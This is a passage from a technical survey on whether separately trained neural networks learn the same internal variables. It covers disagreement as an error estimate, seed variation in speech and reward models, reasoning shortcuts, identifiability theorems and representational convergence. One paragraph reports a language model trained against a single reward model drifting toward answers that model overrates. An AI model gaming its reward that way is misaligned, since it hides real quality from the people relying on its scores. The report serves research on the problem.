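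Their explanation is that the networks, taken together, are calibrated. On pictures that 80% of the networks label "cat" and 20% label "dog", two networks picked at random disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. Calibration means that 80% of these pictures show cats. A network picked at random is wrong about 20% of the cats and 80% of the dogs, so its error rate is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, which is also 0.32. The disagreement and error rates are equal over the whole group of pictures, but on a single picture either can be higher.

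The equality between disagreement and error fails when the networks share a mistake. If all of them label a group of pictures "cat" and a fifth of the pictures show dogs, their disagreement is zero but their error is 20%. Jiang and colleagues tested the equality under shift on a dataset of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. For networks pretrained on a large collection of photographs, it held approximately for most combinations of training and test style. It failed when the networks were trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, and when they were trained on sketches and tested on photographs.

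*A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (Kirsch and Gal, 2022) points out that the explanation is circular when used in practice. To rely on the equality in a new setting, an engineer has to know that the networks are calibrated there. Checking calibration requires labels, and with labels the engineer could measure the error directly. Kirsch and Gal also trained 25 networks and found that calibration got worse as disagreement increased, and was worse still on shifted data. Jiang and colleagues added a caveat about the circularity to the final version of their paper.

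Error and disagreement may be linked even where calibration fails. *ODP-Bench* (2025), which compares methods for predicting performance on shifted data, reports networks that were badly calibrated on two shifted datasets. Ranking the networks by agreement still gave nearly the same order as ranking them by accuracy, with correlations of 0.93 and 0.98, the higher one on the dataset with worse calibration. However, a correct ranking doesn't show how accurate each model is.

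Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a link that doesn't require disagreement to equal error. Plot each network's accuracy on the original test data against its accuracy on shifted data. For many shifts, after a standard rescaling of the percentages, the points lie almost exactly on a straight line. Baek and colleagues then plotted a point for each pair of networks, using the rate at which the two agree instead of their accuracy. When the accuracies lay on a line, so did the agreements, and the two lines nearly coincided. These are some of their results, where a fit of 1 means a perfect line:

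| Shifted data | Slope, accuracy | Slope, agreement | Fit (*R*²), accuracy | Fit (*R*²), agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New version of ImageNet | 0.946 | 0.972 | 0.997 | 0.993 |
| New version of CIFAR-10 (10.2) | 0.768 | 0.839 | 0.999 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images (fMoW) | 0.952 | 0.954 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| Wildlife camera images (iWildCam) | 0.700 | 0.411 | 0.738 | 0.424 |
| Tissue images (Camelyon17) | 0.373 | 0.381 | 0.263 | 0.226 |

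An engineer can draw the agreement line without labels for the shifted data, then use it to estimate accuracy on that data. For the satellite images, if a network has 60% accuracy on the original data, the agreement line gives an estimate of about 55% on the shifted data, while the accuracy line gives 53%. The agreement line fits poorly in the last two rows, which suggests that such estimates would be unreliable there.

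When the two lines coincide, networks that lose accuracy under a shift also lose agreement at a matching rate, so at least some of their new mistakes differ. Baek and colleagues found matching lines only for neural networks and don't claim the pattern is universal. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) notes that neither the accuracy line nor the agreement line holds under every shift. It describes a dataset that researchers rearranged by the amount of blue in the images so that agreement would no longer track accuracy.

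*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) reports the limit most relevant to current practice, since many developers now start from one large pretrained model and adjust it lightly. The lines matched reliably only when each copy began with a different random final layer, the part that turns the pretrained features into an answer. Copies that differed only in the order or selection of their training examples kept agreeing on shifted data even as their accuracy fell. For one image model, accuracy estimates were off by 15% on average with random final layers and by 37% with random data order. A laboratory that tests stability by reshuffling the data may therefore be reassured by agreement between copies that inherited the same mistakes.

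### What changes when the seed changes

The best-known retraining experiments measured accuracy instead of agreement between models. In 2019 McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the ordinary test, but their scores ranged from 0% to 66% on pairs that swapped subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor". D'Amour and colleagues then found similar spreads in several other fields.

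In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a pretrained speech recognition model to 460 hours of audiobook recordings with six random seeds. They compared the runs by word error rate, which is the number of words someone would have to insert, delete or replace to correct a transcript, per 100 words spoken. On held-out audiobook recordings, the six rates were within 0.04 points of each other. On Common Voice, a more varied collection of recordings, they spread over 8.57 points, and the seed that did best on the audiobooks did worst. All six runs began from the same weights, so most of the difference probably came from the order of the training data. Switching off dropout, the other main source of randomness, left 78% of the variation in their main measure of the gap between ethnic groups.

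The lower limit on disagreement, |*e*₁ − *e*₂|, also applies to transcripts. The transcripts from the best and worst seeds must differ by at least 8.57 words per 100, because one set is that much further from the correct text. This gap shows that robustness varies with the seed, not that robust models disagree. Finding robust models that disagree would require choosing runs with equally low error on Common Voice and comparing their transcripts word by word.

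The results for groups of speakers come closer to that comparison. Black speakers had the highest error rate, and it differed by 4.68 points between seeds, while the choice of test recordings accounted for an uncertainty of 1.76 points. After Ginjala and colleagues adjusted for each run's overall error, 81% of the variation in the gap between ethnic groups remained, so runs with similar overall accuracy can distribute their mistakes differently. More varied training data reduced the problem. The seed affected measures of fairness more than the degree of audio compression did in 23 of 30 comparisons with 460 hours of speech, but in only 6 of 30 with 960 hours.

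Developers often miss such differences because they report uncertainty from the test sample alone. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) compares retraining to measuring an object twice to learn how precise a ruler is, and finds that variation between training runs was about twice as large as the error bar people usually quote. A larger test set doesn't reduce this variation. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, collected medical imaging results in which scores typically varied by about 0.01 between seeds. The difference between two single runs then varies by √(0.01² + 0.01²), or about 0.014. In their simulations, a method had to lead by more than three percentage points before they could trust a claim that it was better.

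### Reward models that score the same answers

Reward models allow a more direct comparison of readings. A reward model scores a language model's answers. Developers train it to predict which of two answers people prefer, then use the scores to measure quality, usually on answers that no person has rated.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five copies of a language model with different seeds and fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. The 25 were almost equally accurate on held-out preferences. The largest models for summarising posts had an average accuracy of 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when the reward models were used to choose the best of 16 answers, two models from different pretraining runs chose different answers more than half the time. This was true at every model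 size, for both summarising posts and answering helpfully.

Choosing one answer out of 16 is a demanding test of agreement, because a tiny difference in score can change the choice. Two models that chose at random would differ 94% of the time, so these models agreed much more often than chance. Because their error rates were around 30%, the bound allows two models to disagree on up to 60% of pairs. The experiment therefore shows that equally accurate models can disagree, but not that nearly perfect models can.

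Scores are harder to compare across models than choices are. The usual training objective depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so adding 5 to the score of every answer to one prompt changes none of the predicted preferences. Even perfectly accurate models could therefore give scores that differ by a constant for each prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues added a penalty to fix these constants before averaging scores across models. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) show ten identically configured reward models giving widely different scores to one answer about who created Superman. Without knowing whether the models' constants match, we can't tell how much of that spread reflects disagreement about quality. Variation in benchmark results doesn't have this problem. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) retrained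 a reward model with five seeds and found that its ability to tell apart subtly different answers depended heavily on the seed.

Using a reward model can also create the shift that exposes the disagreement. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a language model to score highly on one reward model, the reward models agreed less about how to rank its new answers. Agreement fell more when training let the language model move further from its starting point, and it was lowest between reward models with different pretraining seeds. This training favours answers that the chosen reward model overrates, and low error on the original preferences does not limit how much another reward model can disagree about those answers.

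## Whether robust predictions fix a model's internal variables: the mathematical results

In many houses, two switches control one staircase light, and the light is on when exactly one of them is up. Suppose a model receives a photograph of both switches, extracts a bit for each (1 for up, 0 for down) and predicts whether the light is on. Its rule is XOR, which outputs 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. If training had reversed the meaning of both bits, so that 1 stood for down, the model would still predict the light correctly, because inverting both bits doesn't change whether they differ.

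This remains true for dark photographs, tilted ones and photographs from other houses, as long as the model can still tell the two positions of a switch apart. No shift in the inputs can reveal the reversal, because no input leads to a wrong output. The model's predictions are perfectly robust, yet both of its internal variables mean the opposite of their names, so robust predictions don't, in general, fix a model's internal variables.

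Training the model on a second label can rule out the reversal. Suppose the model must also predict, from the same two bits, whether both switches are up (their AND). When both switches are down, the reversed bits are 1 and 1, so the model wrongly predicts that both are up.

### Counting the concepts that fit the labels

The staircase model is a small neuro-symbolic model, which combines a neural network that extracts concepts with fixed rules that turn the concepts into a prediction. Developers usually train such models on the final labels alone, because labelling every concept is expensive. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, define a reasoning shortcut as a way of extracting concepts that fits the training labels as well as possible but gives the concepts the wrong meanings. Let *β* be the rule and *α* the map from the true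 concepts *g* to the ones the model extracts. The model predicts every label correctly if

*β*(*α*(*g*)) = *β*(*g*) for every *g* in the data,

and each map that satisfies this condition without returning the true concepts is a shortcut.

If the model reads the whole photograph of the two switches at once, XOR allows 2⁴ = 16 maps, because each of the four true pairs of bits can map to either of two pairs. Only one of these maps is correct. Adding AND leaves four, because the model can still confuse "only the left switch is up" with "only the right switch is up". If a separate part of the model reads each switch, XOR alone leaves two maps, the correct one and the one that reverses both switches, and adding AND leaves only the correct one.

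Collecting more photographs would not reduce these numbers, which already assume that the data contain every combination of switches. Marconato and colleagues confirmed this with three bits and complete data. They trained three kinds of neuro-symbolic model to predict the XOR of all three bits and kept 30 nearly optimal runs of each. Every run had learned a shortcut. When they forced each extracted bit to depend only on its own true bit, no run learned one. That restriction alone would still allow a model to invert two of the three bits. But one way to impose it is to read every bit with the same network, which would have to invert all three bits or none, and inverting all three would change the answer. With two switches, a model with a shared network could still learn a shortcut, because inverting both leaves the answer unchanged.

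Extra labels worked well in an arithmetic task with pictures of handwritten digits. A sum of 4 could come from 1 and 3 or from 2 and 2, but the products of those pairs differ. One kind of model, trained only on sums, scored 99.5 out of 100 on the sums and 0.0 on the digits. Trained on both sums and products, it scored 100 and 99.8. Real tasks rarely come with such extra labels. On a dataset of driving scenes, a model trained on the correct driving actions scored 71.4 on the actions but only 39.4 on the 21 concepts behind them. Labelling the concepts raised the concept score to 60.5 and lowered the action score to 68.2.

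In driving, a shortcut can become dangerous when the rule changes. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that must stop if it detects a red light or a pedestrian. The car can mistake pedestrians for red lights and still stop whenever it should. But if engineers reuse its concepts in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will then drive on when there are pedestrians in the road. Tests on new road scenes under the old rule wouldn't expose this mistake. The overview also gives the general result that if the rule assigns the same label to several combinations of concepts, and the network can represent any map, even unlimited data can't identify the concepts.

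### Shortcuts that the rules allow and shortcuts that training finds

Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, trace shortcuts to symmetries in the rules, meaning relabellings of the concepts that turn every solution into another solution. Inverting both switches is one example. Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, shows that for yes-or-no concepts, symmetries of this kind account for all the alternative solutions if and only if the combinations that fit the rule are the solutions of some set of parity equations, such as "the two bits differ".

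The driving rule fails this condition. Three combinations require the car to stop (a pedestrian, a red light, or both), whereas the number of solutions to a set of parity equations is always a power of two. Inverting one or both bits never maps this set of three combinations onto itself. A researcher who discovers that both switch bits are inverted can fix the error by renaming them, but if a model reports a red light whenever either a red light or a pedestrian is present, renaming the concept can't restore the distinction.

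The rules may also allow many shortcuts that models never learn in training. Xu trained models on arithmetic with handwritten digits, using ten random seeds for each task, and looked for correct answers that the models had reached from wrong digits. Xu found 94 in 40,000 evaluations, all where the correct product was zero. Once a model has recognised one zero, it can misread the other digit without changing the product. The models made no such errors at twelve other values where the rules and the architecture allowed them. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 took the role of zero, the errors shifted to 7.

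A developer usually can't tell in advance which of the permitted solutions training will produce. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) therefore argues that if the data can't distinguish between several concepts, a model should spread its probability evenly over them. Under the common simplifying assumption that the network predicts each concept independently, the model instead picks one without evidence for the choice.

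More detailed tasks leave less room for differences between ordinary networks too. In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) compared layers from 58 image models by stitching, which connects the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small trained adapter. If the combined network stays accurate, the first network's layer contains the information that the second network's layer provides for that task. The two layers carry the same information for the task only if stitching also works in the other direction, and often it doesn't. On a dataset with 100 fine classes grouped into 20 coarse ones, pairs of layers were almost always at least as interchangeable for the coarse task as for the fine one. Layers could also be interchangeable for a task even when one layer's activity poorly predicted the other's,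 because each network may keep different information that the task doesn't need.

### Many networks for one function

The staircase model had a fixed rule, so the meaning of its bits could only vary in ways that the rule tolerated. Most networks learn the later steps as well, and a change in one layer can then compensate for a change in another. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, work out this freedom completely for two-layer linear networks. Such a network multiplies its input *x* by a matrix *W*₁ to get a hidden representation *h*, then multiplies *h* by *W*₂ to get the output. Any invertible matrix *Q* gives another network with the same outputs, since

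(*W*₂*Q*⁻¹)(*QW*₁) = *W*₂*W*₁.

The new network's hidden representation is *Qh* instead of *h*. The hidden layer can also represent parts of the input that don't matter for the task, provided the output weights cancel or ignore them. Braun and colleagues derive formulas for every optimal pair of matrices. To show how little the task constrains the hidden layer, they chose an optimal network whose hidden representations of a set of items formed the shape of an elephant.

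Requiring robustness to shifted data doesn't determine which of these networks is learned, because the error on any dataset depends only on the product *W*₂*W*₁, not on how the network divides it between the two layers. Training data may leave the product undetermined in directions in which the inputs never vary, and a second dataset can determine it there. Braun and colleagues prove that the expected loss from random noise in the inputs is proportional to the squared size of *W*₂*W*₁, so reducing this loss can also rule out some functions but not different ways of computing the same function. The causal model that an observer recovers from an agent's decisions, as in Richens and Everitt's theorem, is also the same for all these networks, because it depends only on the function they compute.

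Noise in the weights can. Consider the function *y* = 2*x* and a network with a single hidden unit, an input weight *a* and an output weight *b*. Any pair with *ab* = 2 computes the function exactly. An error *δ* in the input changes the output by *abδ* = 2*δ*, whichever pair we choose. If the weights themselves have errors *ε*₁ and *ε*₂, the output becomes

(*a* + *ε*₁)(*b* + *ε*₂)*x* = 2*x* + (*bε*₁ + *aε*₂ + *ε*₁*ε*₂)*x*.

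If the two errors are independent and have equal variance, the average squared error grows with *a*² + *b*². The term *ε*₁*ε*₂ adds the same amount for every pair, so we can leave it out of the comparison:

| Input weight *a* | Output weight *b* | Cost of input noise, (*ab*)² | Cost of parameter noise, *a*² + *b*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 16.25 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| √2 | √2 | 4 | 4 |

No pair gives a value below 4, because *a*² + *b*² is never less than 2*ab*. But the pair (−√2, −√2) also gives 4, and its hidden unit falls as *x* rises. So even the strictest test in this example does not determine the sign of the internal variable. The best pair also depends on the kind of noise. If errors in the input weight are typically twice as large as errors in the output weight, the quantity to minimize becomes *a*² + 4*b*², and the best positive pair is (2, 1).

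Now suppose the network has a second input *z*, such as humidity, that has no effect on *y*, and a second hidden unit that holds 3*z* but has an output weight of zero. The network still computes the same function, so neither input noise nor a second dataset reveals the extra unit. Parameter noise does, because an error *ε* in the zero weight adds 3*εz* to the output. If *z* has a mean square of 1, this raises the loss by 9. Without such a test, a researcher could read the humidity perfectly from the hidden layer and wrongly conclude that the network uses it to compute its output.

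For larger linear networks, Braun and colleagues prove that the expected loss from suitably scaled parameter noise is lowest when the total squared size of the hidden activity and the output weights is as small as possible. All networks that achieve this have the same hidden representation up to rotation or reflection, so the similarities between the representations of different inputs are also the same, and they depend only on the training data.

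Penalising the squared size of all the weights, a common practice in training, also determines these similarities, but usually gives different ones from robustness to parameter noise. The two criteria agree if the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. In a task with items arranged in a hierarchy, robustness to parameter noise produced similarities that followed the hierarchy, while minimising the weights produced similarities that reflected both the hierarchy and the statistics of the inputs. A criterion beyond accuracy can therefore fix the representation, but the result can depend on which criterion is used.

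### Tests on a nonlinear network

No one has fully described the optimal solutions for nonlinear networks, so Braun and colleagues tested whether these networks have similar freedom. They trained a network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Its 1,024 hidden units were ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. They then adjusted the weights until the hidden activity for 1,024 training pictures, viewed together, looked like an image of two elephants, without changing the predicted class of any training picture.

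In a further test, with networks from eight random starting points, they changed the weights in ways that preserved the outputs exactly, at least on inputs like the training data:

- They multiplied the weights into a unit by a constant and divided the weights out of it by the same constant.
- They added units with random inputs and no effect on the output.
- They duplicated each unit and halved the output weights of both copies.
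- They added input weights in directions in which the training pictures never vary.

Without noise, none of these changes noticeably increased the error on test pictures. Noise in the pictures harmed only the networks with extra weights in the unused input directions, because noise can activate those weights. Noise in the weights increased the error faster in networks with any of the other three changes, though duplication did less harm because the errors of the two copies partly cancelled. These results match the linear theory, but they only compare networks that Braun and colleagues constructed on purpose.

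Training may not produce such strange networks. The original MNIST networks started from small weights, which tends to produce representations that reflect the task, and Braun and colleagues suggest that ordinary training may favour solutions with small weights. If so, separately trained networks could resemble one another for a reason unrelated to their robustness to shifts. The theorems don't assume a particular training method, so they don't show how often this happens.

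### What identical probabilities determine

A network that outputs probabilities for many labels reveals much more about its last layer than a single number or class does. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, study networks that give an input *x* a representation *f*(*x*), a list of *M* numbers, and give each label *y* a vector *g*(*y*) of the same length. The probability of a label is

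*p*(*y* | *x*) = exp(*f*(*x*) · *g*(*y*)) / Σ exp(*f*(*x*) · *g*(*y*′)),

where the sum runs over all labels *y*′. This is the softmax formula. It covers many image classifiers, as well as language models that predict the next token, which is a word or part of one.

The denominator is the same for every label, so it cancels when we compare a label with a fixed reference label *y*₀:

ln *p*(*y* | *x*) − ln *p*(*y*₀ | *x*) = *f*(*x*) · (*g*(*y*) − *g*(*y*₀)).

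For each label, this is a linear equation in the *M* unknown numbers in *f*(*x*). If *M* of these equations are independent, they determine *f*(*x*) once we know the label vectors. Two networks that assign the same probabilities to every label for every input have the same left-hand sides, so their representations *f* and *f*′ satisfy *f*(*x*) = *Af*′(*x*), where *A* is an invertible matrix that is the same for all inputs. Earlier researchers proved versions of this result, which is known as linear identifiability.

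The theorem has a diversity condition, which requires the differences between label vectors and the differences between representations to each span all *M* dimensions. For the label vectors, this takes more labels than dimensions. GPT-2, an early language model, easily has enough, with about 50,000 tokens as labels and far fewer dimensions. But the condition excludes networks like the one with the idle humidity unit, because their output ignores a dimension. The theorem also covers only the last representation before the output. Nielsen and colleagues describe identifiability in earlier layers as an open problem.

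To see what a linear relation leaves open, suppose two networks predict whether a visitor to a greenhouse will complain of the heat, complain of the humidity, or not complain. Let *t* be the temperature and *h* the humidity, each measured from a suitable zero. Suppose that, relative to no complaint, the log-odds of a complaint about heat equal *t* and the log-odds of a complaint about humidity equal *h*.

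| | Representation | Vector for "heat" | Vector for "humidity" | Vector for "no complaint" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | (*t*, *h*) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Network B | (*t* + *h*, *h*) | (1, −1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |

In Network B, the product for "heat" is (*t* + *h*) − *h* = *t*, as in Network A. The two networks therefore give the same probabilities in every greenhouse and under every shift. Both contain the same two-dimensional space of information, and a linear formula can recover temperature from either. But the first unit holds temperature in Network A and a mixture of temperature and humidity in Network B. Knowing the internal variables up to a linear map therefore fixes the space but not its axes, and we cannot determine which axes to choose by testing the outputs.

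### When the probabilities are only nearly the same

Separately trained networks never match exactly, so the theorem is useful in practice only if nearly identical probabilities imply nearly linear relations. Whether they do depends on how we measure "nearly". A common measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between two networks' probabilities, weighting each label by its probability. Labels to which both networks assign almost no probability therefore hardly affect it.

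Nielsen and colleagues use this in a construction that we can illustrate with four labels. In one network, the vectors for "cat", "dog", "car" and "truck" point north, east, south and west. Each label vector has length 10, and the representation of each picture is a vector of length 1 that points towards its correct label. The other network is the same except that the vectors for "dog" and "car" are swapped, as are the representations of dog and car pictures.

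Both networks give the correct label a probability of about 99.99%, and the KL divergence between them is only about 0.0005. Yet no linear map turns one representation into the other. Cats and cars lie in opposite directions in the original network and at right angles in the rearranged one, and a linear map would have to keep them opposite. The networks' predictions differ in the tiny probabilities they give to wrong labels. For a picture of a cat, the original network gives "dog" about 22,000 times the probability of "car", and the rearranged network does the reverse.

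With label vectors of length 3, the KL divergence would be about 0.13. It tends to zero as the vectors get longer, while the arrangement of the pictures stays the same. Nielsen and colleagues computed three measures for a larger construction of this kind. In the similarity column, 1 would mean that a linear map relates the two representations exactly:

| Length of label vectors | KL divergence | Similarity (mean canonical correlation) | Distance based on log-probabilities |
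|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 | 1.3176 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 | 1.3171 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 | 1.3172 |

They also prove that if every input has a single correct label, two networks can come arbitrarily close to a perfect training loss, and so agree on the labels, while their representations are far from linearly related. Adding shifted pictures to the test doesn't rule this out if both networks classify them correctly and confidently.

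The distance in the last column of the table does limit how much representations can differ. It compares rescaled log-probabilities, measures how much their difference varies across inputs and across labels, and takes the worst case. A label with a probability of one in a billion can therefore matter as much as a likely one. If this distance is at most *ε*, the dissimilarity between the representations, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most 2*Mε*.

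This guarantee is hard to use. With two dimensions it is informative only if *ε* is below 0.25, and with 1,000 only if *ε* is below 0.0005. It also requires the comparison to include all labels but one, however rare they are. Training data provide little information about labels that almost never occur, so two networks can easily differ on them. The same problem arises in language models, because often only a few next words are plausible.

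To test whether the construction resembles what happens in training, Nielsen and colleagues trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and restricted the last representation to two dimensions. Each class formed a cluster. The trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships in one network, but between the automobiles and the horses in another. The two networks had similar test losses, 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation between their representations was only 0.55.

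This experiment is weaker evidence than the theorem, because the two networks didn't make nearly the same predictions. The KL divergence between them was 1.13 in one direction and 1.12 in the other, and the distance based on log-probabilities was about 1.55, far too large for the guarantee to apply. Two dimensions also leave room for only a few neighbours around each class, so the networks had to place some related classes apart. The experiment shows that retraining can rearrange clusters as the construction does, but it doesn't show that this happens in networks of normal size with nearly identical outputs.

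Their other experiment suggests that larger networks may be more alike than the worst case allows, although the task was simple and artificial. They trained networks of different widths to classify points on a plane, with 20 random seeds for each width, and kept those with an accuracy above 90%. Both the log-probabilities and the representations were more similar among the wider networks.

### Which differences a claim can ignore

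Whether two networks have "the same" representation depends on what a researcher wants to claim. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) argues that a claim about representations is incomplete until it specifies which changes only redescribe the same representation. Allowing more such changes makes the claim more general, but leaves fewer properties that the researcher can attribute to the representation.

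Networks A and B compute the same function and differ only in how they store their intermediate results. In Network A, a rise in temperature moves the representation along (1, 0), and a rise in humidity moves it along (0, 1), at right angles to the first direction. In Network B, the same changes move it along (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart. Someone who measured only these angles could wrongly conclude that Network A represents temperature and humidity as separate and Network B represents them as related.

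The table compares several kinds of claim with what the theorems guarantee:

| Claim | Holds in all softmax networks with identical probabilities, if they meet the diversity condition | Holds in all two-layer linear networks that are optimally robust to the same parameter noise |
|---|---|---|
| A linear formula recovers temperature | Yes | Yes |
| The directions for temperature and humidity are at right angles | No | Yes |
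| Two inputs have representations a certain distance apart | No | Yes |
| A single unit holds temperature alone | No | No |

A "yes" means that if the claim is true of one network in the group, it is true of all of them. The claim in the last row fails even for the networks most robust to parameter noise, because a rotation preserves angles and distances but can spread the representation of temperature over several units.

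The same distinction affects interventions. Researchers often look for a concept by training a probe, a simple formula that estimates the concept from the representation. In Network B, a linear probe for temperature subtracts the second unit from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). Adding (1, −1) to the representation raises the temperature by 2 but also lowers the humidity by 1. The change that raises only the temperature is (1, 0). In Network A, (1, 0) is both the probe's weights and the correct change, which makes the two easy to confuse. Yao and colleagues prove that converting a probe into a direction of change requires an extra choice about how to measure lengths and angles, and they find published analyses that use one as the other without stating that choice.

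Choosing particular axes requires a further assumption, commonly sparsity, which means that only a few features are active for any input. Suppose each input activates one of two features with a strength of 1. On the correct axes, the representations are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the absolute values in each add up to 1. After a rotation of 45 degrees, they add up to about 1.41. A penalty on this sum therefore favours the correct axes, though it can't determine their order or signs. Sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite a model's activity as a sparse sum of features, depend on this preference.

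A sparsity penalty helps recover the real variables only if they are sparse. Suppose heat and humidity always rise together in a greenhouse. With one axis for each variable, an input might be represented as (1, 1), which sums to 2. An axis halfway between them would represent the same input with one number, about 1.41, so the penalty would favour the mixture.

In some architectures, the function a model computes does not determine the angles between its internal vectors. In a language model's attention mechanism, the dot product of one token's query vector and another's key vector determines how much the model draws on the second token when it processes the first. Multiplying one component of every key by 10 and dividing the same component of every query by 10 leaves these products unchanged, but it can turn the keys (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles, into (10, 1) and (10, −1),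 which are about 11 degrees apart. Yao and colleagues point out that KeyDiff, which saves memory by discarding stored keys according to the angles between them, could therefore discard different tokens in two models that compute the same function.

Yao and colleagues accept that the angles in a particular trained network are facts about that network. They add that a researcher has to show that this geometry stays the same across seeds and training runs before attributing it to anything more general than one training run.

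## Whether separately trained networks arrive at the same internal variables in practice

Two networks can make the same predictions from very different internal variables. The theorems don't establish how often training produces such pairs, so researchers have compared trained networks directly. Most asked whether larger or more capable networks are more alike. Few measured robustness, and those who did tested resistance to small changes to images designed to cause errors.

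### The case for convergence

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on the same statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows of the things outside. Photographs and sentences are like shadows of the same world, so a network trained on either might recover the world's structure.

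They give three reasons to expect this. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves fewer options. Larger networks can represent more functions, so networks of different designs are more likely to be able to represent the best solution. Training also tends to favour simple solutions, perhaps more strongly in larger networks, which would keep them from using their extra capacity for unusual representations. The first reason fits the staircase model, where a second label ruled out the reversed switches.

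Huh and colleagues also prove convergence in an idealised world, where each event produces exactly one image and one sentence, and neither loses any information. One network learns which images tend to occur close together in time, and another learns the same about sentences. For a common family of training objectives, the best representation gives two inputs *a* and *b* a similarity of

log [P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*)P(*b*))]

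plus a constant. The fraction compares how often *a* and *b* occur together with how often they would do so by chance. If lightning and thunder occur together eight times as often as chance would predict, the logarithm is about 2.1. It has the same value for images and for sentences, because each image matches exactly one sentence, so both networks end up with the same similarities.

Real captions lose information, since "a dog in a park" fits thousands of different photographs. Huh and colleagues accept that their proof doesn't cover such cases, and they found that more detailed captions made language and vision models more alike. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models share structure but argues that inferring an underlying reality from it is unmotivated. It points out that the proof gets identical similarities for every kind of data by assuming that the different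 kinds of data match one to one.

Huh and colleagues gave two networks matching inputs, found each input's nearest neighbours in each representation, and counted how many the two lists shared. Among 78 vision models that differed in architecture, training objective and data, they found that the models that did well on more tasks were more alike. They then compared vision models with language models, using Wikipedia images and their captions, and found that better language models resembled vision models more. However, the overlap reached only 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. With ten neighbours per input, the two lists shared fewer than two on average, although unrelated representations of 1,024 inputs would share only about 0.1 neighbours. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 indicates weak alignment or strong alignment obscured by noise.

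These experiments measured competence, not robustness. A model that does well on many tasks can still lose accuracy when the lighting changes.

### Similarity that comes from size alone

Larger networks can look more alike for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two such effects, one from network width and one from depth.

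The width effect concerns scores such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares all the similarities between inputs at once. It equals 1 when two representations match up to rotation and scale. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give a formula for its average value when someone matches up the inputs at random:

√(*p*₁*p*₂)/(*n* − 1),

where *n* is the number of inputs and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the effective numbers of dimensions in the two representations. With 1,024 inputs, the average is about 0.10 if each representation has 100 effective dimensions and 0.39 if each has 400. For the overlap of ten nearest neighbours, it is about 0.01 whatever the width.

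The depth effect arises because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the highest score. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare, so a high score is more likely to occur by chance.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the inputs of one network, so that images no longer match their captions, and repeating the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers. They do this many times and take as a threshold *c* the score that only about 5% of the shuffled analyses exceed. The calibrated score is

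(*s* − *c*)/(1 − *c*),

where *s* is the original score, or zero if *s* is below the threshold. A score of 0.45 with a threshold of 0.40 becomes 0.08, while a score of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.10 becomes 0.22, so calibration can reverse the order of two scores.

Gröger and colleagues compared 204 pairs of vision and language models before and after calibrating the similarity measures. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. In a further test, the models increasingly agreed on which inputs were close together but not on how close they were. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge only on local neighbourhoods. They didn't test any model under distribution shift.

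CKA covers all the inputs and compares the numerical values of their similarities, whereas neighbour overlap is local and ignores those values. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separated these two differences with a measure that covers all the inputs but does not compare numerical values. The measure joins each network's inputs into a tree with the smallest possible total link length, then counts the links that two networks' trees share. The overlap was above chance for all 204 pairs and generally rose with model size, as neighbour overlap did.

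Next they required the distances to match as well. A shared link between two inputs counted for

exp(−|ln(*d*₁/*d*₂)|/*τ*),

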